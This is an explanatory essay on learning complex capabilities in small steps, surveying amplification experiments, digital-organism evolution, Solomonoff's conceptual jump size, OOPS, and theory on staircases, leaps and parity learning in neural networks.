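Permutation powering is one example, with σ as the shuffle. H can look up a single application of σ and always gets the right answer, so it can work out σ² and σ³ without help. X answers at random at first, so its help is useless, but it trains on the answers for σ² and σ³ and learns to give them directly. H can then find σ⁴(x) by asking X for y = σ²(x) and then for σ²(y). In the same way, it can answer every power up to 7. Once X has learned those, H can use its help to answer powers up to 15, and later rounds extend this to 31 and then 63. In each round, the combined system is a little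 more capable than X alone, and X learns to imitate it.

H cannot divide shortest-path questions as cleanly, because it has no reliable way to find the first point on the path. H asks X for a guess, then gets a second candidate, either another guess from X or a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are next to the starting point, H asks X which is closer to the destination and keeps that one. So X improves by comparing candidates using its own distance estimates, which also improve.

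To call H less often, the researchers trained a second network to copy its decisions, and X learned from the answers that this copy produced with X's help. They compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which an identical network was trained on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it took about twice as much computation per question. Its main advantage was that it needed less expert input. It used at most 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

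Mistakes carried over between rounds. An answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below, so if X were right 99% of the time on powers 16 to 31, and its errors were independent, the combined system would be right about 98% of the time on powers 32 to 63. In measurements too, the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, but the losses were small enough for training to succeed.

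The experiments answered part of Yudkowsky's objection, since training stayed stable with no outside reward. The training did have some grounding, though, because H's lookups and rules for combining answers were always correct. The experiments also could not reveal an obstruction, because the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to divide. Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. They also had to make sure the training questions included every subquestion H might ask, which was easy for these tasks but would be a hard design problem for open-ended ones.

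The small-steps requirement faces a further difficulty because X keeps H's answers but not the method H used to find them. The researchers expected that the network would generally not follow H's procedure, and considered this an advantage because a trained network may find a more efficient method that treats the problem as a whole. But this means a reviewer can check every rule in H without learning how X gets its answers.

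### What followed

OpenAI said in its announcement that it planned to replace the hand-written program with real people. Ought was already running experiments with people. In autumn 2018, it had programmers work on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each person had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In all, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

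The relay's longest chain, with 41 people, made substantial progress but failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. In other chains, people spent their whole turn reading the notes. One participant recalled getting furthest when the previous person had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which needed no understanding of the larger problem.

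This is weak evidence about obstructions. The volunteers had little practice, most of them worked on only a few problems, and Ought did not carefully compare them with people working alone. Still, the bug is a small, real version of the relativity puzzle, because finding it took more understanding than a volunteer could gain in one turn.

In 2019, Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. In one experiment, each participant judged a single step of an argument about a film review without seeing the review or the other steps. The group identified some of the invalid arguments by spotting implausible steps. Evaluating work in small steps is easier than producing it that way, because an expert has already found the intermediate steps.

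Language models later took over the workers' role. By dividing arithmetic tasks into parts, the research group EleutherAI got GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to solve tasks it otherwise could not. The group presented this as preliminary evidence that the approach could work with real models. By 2022, according to its *Factored Cognition*, Ought had released a programming library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. In these programs, unlike in X, the division into parts stays visible when the system runs. Researchers have since explored the other half of the idea, in which a model learns from its own improved answers, through self-training experiments on language models.

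### Capabilities with no useful halfway stage

A chain could also fail because a capability is useless until it is complete. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion among researchers who go by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Kaarel argues that the wheel is a simple idea that people can invent by thinking, but "local learning (evolution) struggles to invent wheels". Local learning here means making small changes to what already exists and keeping the ones that help, and a partly formed wheel presumably helps very little. Kaarel suspects that gradient descent could not directly invent most mathematical concepts either, at any scale possible in this universe.

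Kaarel's cleaner example is a task where the answer is 1 if an odd number of certain inputs are 1. Suppose there are a hundred random inputs and only ten of them matter. A learner that has identified nine of the ten and checks whether an odd number of those are 1 will do no better than chance. Finding only some of the inputs doesn't improve accuracy, so the learner has no small improvements to build on. A person who thought of using linear algebra could still solve the problem easily.

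Lucius answers that a learner can take small steps in its thinking without taking small steps through finished designs. Someone who wants to build a car might first design one for an imaginary setting where wheels turn without an engine, then use that design as a starting point for a real one. Kaarel partly allows for this, since evolution is local and still produced people who can invent concepts. Dmitry thinks the path still matters, and that a "learning story" has to connect a generic starting point to whatever the network ends up with, one small change at a time. A network that already had some grasp of language and logic might solve the odd-number task this way, but its solution would be roundabout rather than the most compact one.

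On this view, whether a capability has a halfway stage depends on which changes are possible and what gets rewarded along the way. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the role of rewards directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else.

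An organism could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits, but only if every bit of the output was correct. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The organisms had only one built-in logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Performing EQU takes at least five uses of NAND, coordinated with other instructions. The rewards grew with difficulty, from doubling processing speed for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

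| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 environments, one for every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each of them, so no single function or pair was essential. It never evolved in the 50 populations that got no rewards for simpler functions, even though they produced more different programs on average, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million when all the simpler functions were rewarded. EQU might still be able to evolve without those rewards, since a true success rate of up to about 6% could plausibly give zero out of 50. But the difference from 23 out of 50 is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

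Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could evolve from simpler useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The reply is a fair defence of Darwin, but it does not answer Kaarel's argument. EQU had useful halfway stages because the researchers rewarded them, and when they stopped rewarding those stages, EQU, like the wheel, did not evolve.

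The researchers could also reconstruct every step that led to EQU. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough to turn the original program into one that performs EQU, but the actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps. Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in the population they examined most closely, 45 helped the organism, 48 made no difference and 18 harmed it. The program that first performed EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for that function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions.

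One of the harmful steps came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried that version of the program. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the step just before it was harmful when it happened but necessary for EQU to appear.

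A developer who accepted only changes that improved the system would have blocked those three routes, although the populations might have found others. Christiano's definition of reachability allows such routes, because a policy in the chain can be worse than the one before it. In 19 of the 23 populations, the final step to the function with the largest reward was a single mutation, the smallest possible edit to the program.

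Rewards for intermediate stages need not target the final ability so directly. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put digital organisms in environments where they had to use past experience to make good decisions. One population evolved a way to count its steps, a complex behaviour that was only indirectly related to fitness. It is a single case, but it suggests that experimenters do not have to foresee every useful intermediate stage.

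These counts do not carry over to neural networks, which learn differently. Mutation tries random changes, whereas gradient descent calculates which direction to move every weight at once to reduce the error. Gradient descent can also follow improvements too small to change any final answer, while an organism with 31 of 32 bits correct received the same reward as one with none. Some capabilities that look all-or-nothing from a network's answers may therefore develop gradually inside it. But a population can keep a damaged variant alive in two of its 3,600 members, while ordinary gradient descent keeps moving a single network towards lower error, so it is less likely to pass through a much worse state on the way to a better one.

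The design of the experiment does carry over. Lenski and colleagues kept the target fixed and removed the rewards for simpler functions, which showed that reaching the target depended on those rewards. The equivalent for a neural network is to train it on a complex task with and without the simpler ones, and compare how often it learns the complex task.

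## How to measure the size of a step

In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, the single mutation that usually completed EQU was a tiny edit but a large gain in ability. Calling a step "small" is therefore meaningless without saying how its size is measured.

### Conceptual jump size

Ray Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, measured a step by how long a machine would take to find it. His machine works through a sequence of problems. Each one gives it an input and the desired output, and the machine looks for a program that turns the first into the second. The conceptual jump size of a problem is

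t/p,

where t is the time needed to test the solution and p is the probability that the machine assigns to that solution, given what it already knows.

Leonid Levin's universal search shows why t/p is a good measure of the time needed to find a solution. The search sets a time limit T and gives each candidate program a share equal to its probability, so a candidate with probability 1/1,000 gets a thousandth of the time. If no candidate succeeds, the search doubles T and starts again. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a round never takes longer than T. A solution with probability p that needs time t gets enough time once T reaches t/p, and all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one. Solomonoff gives 2t/p as the limit on the total time. If the last doubling overshoots, the worst case is closer to 4t/p, but the time is still proportional to t/p.

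According to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Ray Solomonoff was already using t/p as a rough estimate before he met Levin, but had no proof that a search could achieve it. t/p is an upper bound because the machine may find a better solution than the one its trainer had in mind.

Suppose a solution takes a microsecond to test and has probability 10⁻¹⁶. Its jump size is 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine then learns enough from other problems to describe the same solution in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the jump size falls to 100 seconds. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) similarly describes learning as capturing structure in data that reduces the time needed to solve new tasks.

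### What a library saves

Suppose a machine searches for a program of known length, built from 16 equally likely instructions, and every candidate takes the same time to test. If the program has 12 instructions, there are 16¹² candidates, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Testing them all at a million per second would take about nine years.

Now suppose the program consists of three parts with four instructions each, and the machine first learns each part by solving a separate problem. Each part then becomes a new instruction in the library.

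| What the machine looks for | Candidates |
|---|---|
| First part | 16⁴ = 65,536 |
| Second part | 17⁴ = 83,521 |
| Third part | 18⁴ = 104,976 |
| Whole program, made of the three parts | 19³ = 6,859 |
| Total | 260,892 |

The four searches take about a quarter of a second. They are so much faster because their times add up, whereas the possibilities for the three parts multiply when the machine has to find them all at once.

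All of this reduction in search depends on someone supplying problems that show when each part is right. Without them, the machine would have to try sequences of three four-instruction programs. There are 65,536 such programs, so there are 65,536³ possible sequences, which is the same 16¹² as before. The rewards for simpler functions helped Lenski's organisms in a similar way.

Solomonoff called a series of such problems a training sequence. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* traces the idea back to his early paper "An Inductive Inference Machine". A trainer can design a sequence by starting with a hard problem that they can already solve. The trainer splits the solution into simpler functions, splits those in turn, invents a problem for each, and presents the problems in reverse order. A trainer who knows the solution can also calculate each jump size in advance.

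This does not help much with problems nobody has solved. Grace Solomonoff reports Alex Solomonoff's suggestion to run short searches on all available data and build a training sequence from any regularities they find, though this would be very slow. Ray Solomonoff expected that trainers would sometimes fail to break a jump into smaller ones even when they knew the answer. They could then give the machine hints or, as a last resort, program the missing function into it directly, which he called "brain surgery".

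A library also makes programs that don't use it harder to find. A 12-instruction program that uses none of the three new parts is now one of 19¹² candidates, nearly eight times as many as before.

### The Towers of Hanoi

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) applies universal search to a series of tasks. Its system, OOPS, stores each successful program permanently. It spends half of its search time on extensions of its latest successful program and half on fresh programs. Any new program can call old code, or copy and edit it. A program's opening instructions can also make the instructions in old code more probable, but only while OOPS searches for ways to continue that program.

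The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short program can solve the puzzle for any n. It moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the smaller ones back on top, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

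Without preparation, OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it first on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, which, like Hanoi, can be solved by a short program that calls itself. OOPS found a program that works for every n in about 0.3 days. About three days into the run, while working on three disks, it found a Hanoi program that works for any number of disks. It completed all 60 tasks, up to n = 30 for both problems, in four days.

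The Hanoi program draws on the earlier one without calling it. Its first three instructions make every instruction in the earlier program more probable, and its other seven include three of those instructions, which define, call and end a procedure. With this help, the whole ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without it, the seven essential instructions alone had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is about 2,000, and Schmidhuber put the speed-up at "1000 or so", enough to shorten a search from several years to a few days. The speed-up is estimated from the probabilities, since the search without the earlier program ran for only about a week.

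Not every easier task helped. OOPS solved the first five cases of the ones-and-twos task by making one clumsy program longer and longer. For n = 6 it abandoned that program and found a new five-instruction program that works for every n. According to Schmidhuber, the earlier solutions did not speed up this discovery, although they were for the same task. The task that helped with Hanoi had looked unrelated to it.

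The results also depended on the initial library, which contained 73 instructions. Schmidhuber had raised the probabilities of some that suited the tasks. He calculates that if the library had contained only the seven essential Hanoi instructions, all equally likely, the solution would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. OOPS could then have solved the puzzle for ten disks within an hour without first solving an easier task, but choosing those seven instructions requires knowing the solution.

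Faster computers make only slightly larger jumps possible. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit, might find, within a minute, an extra 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. A 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries, because every extra bit doubles the search. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber also expects useful pieces of old code to become harder to find as stored programs accumulate, as they do in modern skill libraries.

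### Regularities that appear after recoding

A library of programs makes some solutions easier to express. Learned parts can also reveal patterns that the original data hid. Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, give a small example in which a learner must predict the output from x₁ and x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Difference between x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
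| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output, because the output is 1 half the time for each value of x₁. Knowing x₂ alone helps a little. But the output is 1 exactly when the difference is 1, so a learner that already computes differences can read the rule from the last column.

Clark and Thornton call a regularity type-1 if it shows up in the frequencies of the original data, and type-2 if it appears only after some recoding. Type-2 regularities are much harder to find because any computation could be the right recoding. Kaarel's odd-number task is a pure type-2 case. When Clark and Thornton trained neural networks on 12 of the 16 cases of a four-input version, the networks usually learned all 12 but did little better than chance on the other four. The test is tiny, but it shows that a network can fit every training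 example without learning the rule.

Clark and Thornton propose turning a type-2 problem into a series of type-1 problems. In their poker example, a learner can only compare numbers for equality and take differences, but it can still recognise a straight by checking that each card is one higher than the card before. Once it has detectors for straights and two pairs, it can use their outputs as new inputs and learn that a straight beats two pairs. Each detector does part of the computation, so the rest is easier to learn. They argue that learners facing realistic problems have to work this way, though their argument is based on the size of the search and does not rule out other methods.

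In *Many-Layered Learning*, Utgoff and Stracuzzi (2002) call what a learner could now pick up easily its "frontier of receptivity". Learning something on the frontier moves the frontier outwards. They tested the idea on two rules from solitaire. One allows a card to be placed on another if it is a different colour and exactly one rank lower. The other requires the same suit and a rank one higher. Their network received each card only as a number from 0 to 51, so it first had to learn where each suit begins and ends, then the suits, then ranks and colours, and so on through six layers.

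The researchers trained one layer at a time and gave every unit its own correct answers. The six layers took 2, 2, 557, 3, 2 and 2 passes through the data, and training took 13 seconds in total. If steps are measured by counting layers, all six are the same size, but the third took more than 100 times as much training as any other. This is probably because it had to learn each card's rank, which is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

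Ordinary training, which adjusts all the layers using only the final errors, failed on networks with more than two hidden layers, even when the researchers supplied the right connections. They note that the comparison was unfair because only the layered method received answers for the intermediate concepts. The result is also from 2002, and much deeper networks now train routinely.

The card rules also show that the size of a step depends on what the network has already learned. In Utgoff and Stracuzzi's hand-designed network, the same-suit rule needs 25 learned units if the network starts from nothing, but only six more if it has already learned the different-colours rule. In a second experiment, they gave each new unit access to everything learned before it, which makes the list of inputs grow with every layer. They warn that this approach will not scale to large problems.

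### Teaching a concept in lessons

Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can learn every logical formula of moderate size from examples alone. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) proves that a learner can succeed if a teacher breaks the formula into subconcepts and teaches one per lesson. Each subconcept uses "and" or "or" to join two things the learner already has.

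Their example is a simplified American tax definition of a dependent. It uses seven yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether the person is the taxpayer's child, is under 19 or is in college. Teaching the definition takes seven lessons. One teaches "my child or my parent", another teaches "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine these with other facts.

In each lesson, the learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples. If these rules disagree about a new case, it answers "I don't know". The learner never gives a wrong yes or no, provided the correct rule is among the candidates, and with high probability it rarely has to answer "I don't know". It can also identify which subconcept caused the uncertainty and request more examples of it, and a person checking the learner would know which subconcept to examine.

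With K candidates, the number of examples m needed for a lesson is at least

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is the error rate the learner can tolerate and δ is the chance of an unlucky set of examples. The logarithm appears because every extra example makes a bad candidate less likely to survive. Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds only a fixed number of examples.

### Where the measures disagree

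Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a solution, or −log₂ p, where p is the solution's probability. If there are K equally likely candidates, this is log₂ K. Search time is proportional to K, while the data needed grows with ln K. Adding ten bits to the description therefore multiplies search time by 1,024 but adds only about seven to the ln K term in the formula for m, the amount of data needed.

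In the tax example, the first line of the definition can join any two of the seven facts, negated or not, with "and" or "or", which gives 182 candidates. The seventh line can also use the six earlier results and has 650. A learner taught line by line has to consider 2,772 candidates in all. One that sees only labels for the finished concept must find the whole combination. Allowing a 1% error rate and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample each time, the comparison is:

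| Measure | All seven lines at once | Line by line |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 60 bits | 60 bits in total, at most 9.3 per lesson |
| Search cost | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ candidates | 2,772 candidates |
| Data needed | About 4,600 examples | About 7,400 examples in total, at most 1,100 per lesson |

Dividing the concept cuts the search by a factor of about 300 trillion, but it increases the total data needed and leaves the total description length unchanged. Rivest and Sloan's guarantee requires many more examples than this, because each lesson must meet a stricter limit to keep errors from building up.

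A single program can also take far longer to find on one task than on another, even though its description length is the same, because search time depends on how long the program runs. OOPS found its Hanoi program while working on three disks, where a test is quick. On 30 disks the same program ran for 33 billion steps. If Schmidhuber had started with that task, the search time t/p would have been about 3.5 × 10²⁰ steps, which would have taken his computer millions of years.

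Other measures compare tasks rather than solutions. *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) describes a series of increasingly difficult tasks and measures each step by the complexity of the simplest machine that converts examples of one task into examples of the next. In a well-behaved series, this complexity settles to a constant. The steps in the Towers of Hanoi were far from equal for OOPS, even though adding one disk at a time looks like such a series. OOPS needed days of searching to get to three disks and no further search for the other 27 tasks. For gradient descent, researchers use a measure called the leap, which counts how many new input variables a network must combine at once.

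All of these measures except Chang and Bisk's depend on what the learner already has. Solomonoff's choice of starting language can make a large practical difference, even though it matters little in theory. A fixed set of instructions can translate programs for one machine into programs for another, but if those instructions take 30 bits, they can multiply the search by a billion.

The dependence on the library is a serious problem for a safety reviewer. In the library example, the smallest search, with 6,859 candidates, produces the complete 12-instruction program. This step would most easily pass a limit on jump size, because t/p measures how hard a program is to find, not what it can do.

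A fixed limit also permits larger additions as the library grows. Suppose reviewers allow any step with up to 110,000 candidates, which is enough for every search in the example. Once the library contains several 12-instruction programs, one step can join three of them into a program equivalent to 36 of the original instructions. If the library has at most 47 entries, that search has fewer than 104,000 candidates, so the step is allowed. The next step could join three of these larger programs into one equivalent to 108 instructions, and it would also be allowed if the library still had at most 47 entries.

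## What gradient descent learns step by step

Solomonoff's conceptual jump size suits a machine that tests candidate programs one at a time. Gradient descent adjusts weights instead, so it learns a skill quickly only if a small shift towards that skill already reduces the error noticeably. For some simple functions, researchers can calculate when such a shift exists.

### Staircases and leaps

Suppose each training example has d inputs, every input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on only a few of them. The network has to find out which ones matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of this kind:

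x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The sum and the product depend on the same three inputs. A linear method, which only adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features, needs on the order of d³ examples or more to learn either one. A two-layer neural network can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn the product alone from so few.

A single neuron in the first layer shows why. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_dx_d and applies a curved function to the total. The weights start out random, at about 1/√d each, and training has to make w₁, w₂ and w₃ large. The initial gradient for w₁ depends on the average of the label times x₁, weighted by how sensitive the neuron's output is to a change in its total. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, multiplying it by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1. This averages to zero except for a small term that the weighting adds, which is proportional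 to w₂w₃, or about 1/d. Each of the three weights therefore gets a strong gradient only once the other two are large. With 100 inputs, the initial gradient is about 0.01, and random variation between examples hides it until the network has seen roughly 10,000 of them.

For the sum, the term x₁ gives w₁ a strong push from the start. The push on w₂ comes mainly from x₁x₂ and is proportional to w₁, so it becomes strong once w₁ has grown. The push on w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂. Researchers call such functions staircases because each term helps the network learn one more variable.

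The leap measures how far a function departs from this pattern. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products like the ones above. When these products are placed in some order, each one adds a certain number of variables that no earlier product contained. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. It is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. It is also 1 for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, since the network can learn all four variables from the single terms before it learns their product.

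Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, relate the leap to training time. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after one example or a small batch. If every update uses a fresh example, they expect training to take about

d^max(leap − 1, 1) updates and d^max(leap, 2) total computing time,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Total time is larger because each update has to calculate a slope for all d inputs. Here is what the formula gives for three functions of the same six variables:

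| Function to learn | Leap | Updates | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + ... + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |

Adding x₁x₂x₃ to the label cuts the number of updates by a factor of a million, even though the network then has more to learn. It also changes the task, so a developer who wants only the six-way product would have to supply the same information another way, such as through extra training targets.

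In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on a sum of four products, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 inputs. The error stayed almost flat for long periods and dropped quickly each time the network learned the next group of inputs. Learning the first input took roughly d updates, where d is the total number of inputs. Each of the next two groups of four took roughly d³ updates, and the final group of five took roughly d⁴. The network learned the simpler products first, even though nobody had arranged the examples by difficulty.

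### How much of this is proved

The formula is a conjecture in its general form. It covers fully connected networks with ordinary random starting weights, trained to minimise squared error on inputs that are independent of one another. It assumes the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows, and allows for rare exceptions in which the coefficients of the products have special values.

The leap-1 case has the strongest support. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that for very wide two-layer networks, a leap of 1 is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient apart from the rare exceptions. For larger leaps, their 2023 proof that training succeeds at the predicted speed covers only certain functions of Gaussian inputs (numbers drawn from a bell curve), in which each product contains the one before it. The proof also needs a modified training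 procedure that trains the two layers one after the other and stops the weights from growing too large.

They also proved a lower bound for inputs of ±1. Methods that use noisy averages of the label multiplied by some function of the inputs need on the order of d^leap queries. This matches the conjectured training time, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because SGD uses individual examples rather than noisy averages.

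A small leap also doesn't guarantee an easy task if many variables matter. Suppose the label is a sum of P inputs with different weights, plus the product of a large subset of those inputs. The leap is 1, and the network quickly learns from the single terms which inputs are relevant. But it must still learn to multiply many of them, which Abbe and colleagues say may be hard.

The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. For Gaussian inputs, the function x³ − 3x has a leap of 3, because a variable counts once for each power, so the formula predicts about d² fresh examples. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), a network that sees the same examples more than once needs only about d of them to start picking out the relevant direction. That is fewer than the d^1.5 that Abbe and colleagues had conjectured to be the best possible with reused data. *From Information to Generative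 Exponent* (2025) reports more generally that a quantity closely related to the leap governs how many fresh examples SGD needs, but that other methods can depend on a different quantity that is never larger and sometimes much smaller. A safety reviewer who set a limit on the leap would therefore have to specify the training method as well.

### Why parity is the standard hard case

A parity is the product of a hidden set of ±1 inputs. It equals −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1, so Kaarel's odd-number task is a parity. Parities are hard to learn because any two different ones agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. Comparing a wrong guess with the labels therefore does not show how close the guess is.

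Theorists make this precise with statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the standard result that any such algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance to learn arbitrary parities. With d inputs, there are 2^d possible hidden sets, and each query can test only about 1/τ² of them. For 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.001, a query tests about a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities, so a learner could need more than 10²⁴ queries.

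Yet the examples themselves contain plenty of information. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each example becomes a linear equation for whether the hidden inputs add up to an odd or an even number. Slightly more than d of these equations are usually enough to find the hidden set by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. This is the linear-algebra shortcut Kaarel had in mind. It works because it combines individual examples exactly, whereas averaging them loses the information.

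*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that the standard result does not explain why a single fixed parity is hard to learn, because it concerns learners that must cope with any hidden set. In the product of all d inputs, for example, nothing is hidden, and a learner designed for that function would need no queries. Yet in practice, gradient methods learn it no more easily than smaller parities. Earlier work had shown that SGD can learn any parity if someone designs the network and its starting weights so that training in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. The hardness therefore applies to ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights, not to gradient descent under all conditions.

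### Supplying the intermediate answers

If a network can't find a long product because its parts give no signal, a teacher can add a signal for each part. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that this can make an infeasible task feasible.

The main example has d input bits, half of which form a hidden set, and the network must predict whether that set contains an odd number of 1s. The training data also includes the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the whole set. Suppose there are eight input bits and the four hidden ones are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first pair is odd and the second is even, so the whole set is odd. The training sequence is the eight input bits followed by "odd", "even" and "odd". The network learns to predict those three answers in turn, much as a language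 model writes out a chain of thought.

Without the intermediate answers, gradient descent on the full data distribution needs a number of updates exponential in d to do noticeably better than guessing. With them, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates polynomial in d. Each answer now depends on two earlier items in the sequence, while the original task required combining d/2 bits at once.

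During training the network receives the correct earlier answers, but afterwards it must use its own, so a mistake in one answer can cause mistakes in later ones. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on all the answers in the sequence. For 256 bits there are 127 answers, so an error rate of 0.01% on each would give a final error rate of at most about 1.3%.

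The result extends to every yes-or-no function that a computer can compute in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the teacher supplies the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned in polynomial time from the final answers alone. Rivest and Sloan had shown something similar for a special-purpose learner taught one concept per lesson. Here a neural network learns all the gates together by gradient descent, although in the proof only its recurrent weights are trained.

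Wies and colleagues also tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. It easily learned the 32-bit version with intermediate answers, but had learned nothing without them after more than two million updates.

The teacher helps considerably in both the theory and the experiment. It has to know which bits are in the hidden set to give the parity of each pair, and it needs the whole circuit for a general function. Like Solomonoff's training sequences, this kind of teaching is little help with a capability that nobody has managed to break down. The number of answers the teacher gives also grows with the size of the task, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

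### Learning long chains from short ones

Parity is a limited model of composition because a shallow network can represent it, so the only difficulty is in learning it. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the order of operations matters and the network appears to need more layers as the chain of operations gets longer.

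The task requires the network to combine facts in the prompt with facts it must store. In one example, the prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the network has to answer what day John plays. To do this, it needs the stored fact that a quarterback plays football.

The mathematical version uses permutations, which are rearrangements of N items. Each prompt contains a different set of k permutations, σ₁, ..., σₖ. The network must also learn k fixed permutations, π₁, ..., πₖ, which never appear in the prompt. Starting from an item x, it must apply π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on up to σₖ. For example, with k = 2 and five items, π₁ might send 2 to 4, σ₁ send 4 to 1, π₂ send 1 to 3, and σ₂ send 3 to 5. Given σ₁, σ₂ and the starting item 2, the network must output 5.

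A transformer can do this with log₂ k + 1 layers when k is a power of two. The first layer applies one hidden permutation and the prompt permutation that follows it, which together make one hop. Each later layer doubles the number of hops by joining two results from the layer before, so five layers are enough for 16 hops.

Finding the right weights is harder. Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm that sees only complete chains needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) is an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. By the usual rule of thumb for how many examples an accurate average requires, either the computation or the amount of data must grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Roughly Nk examples contain enough information in principle, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the obstacle is again how the learner uses the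 data.

If the training data includes chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k hops, gradient descent can learn the task from about k⁴N⁶ examples, again ignoring logarithms. Doubling the chain length then multiplies the required data by about 16. Without the shorter chains, doubling the length roughly squares the lower bound.

They prove this for two kinds of training. One presents the chains in stages, from shortest to longest. The other presents all the lengths together from the start, and it works because each layer depends on the one below. Until a layer has learned something, its output carries no information for the layer above, so the gradient for that next layer is close to zero. In the idealised version of the argument, the first update trains the first layer, the second update trains the second, and so on, so the network learns the lengths in order even though the data is unordered.

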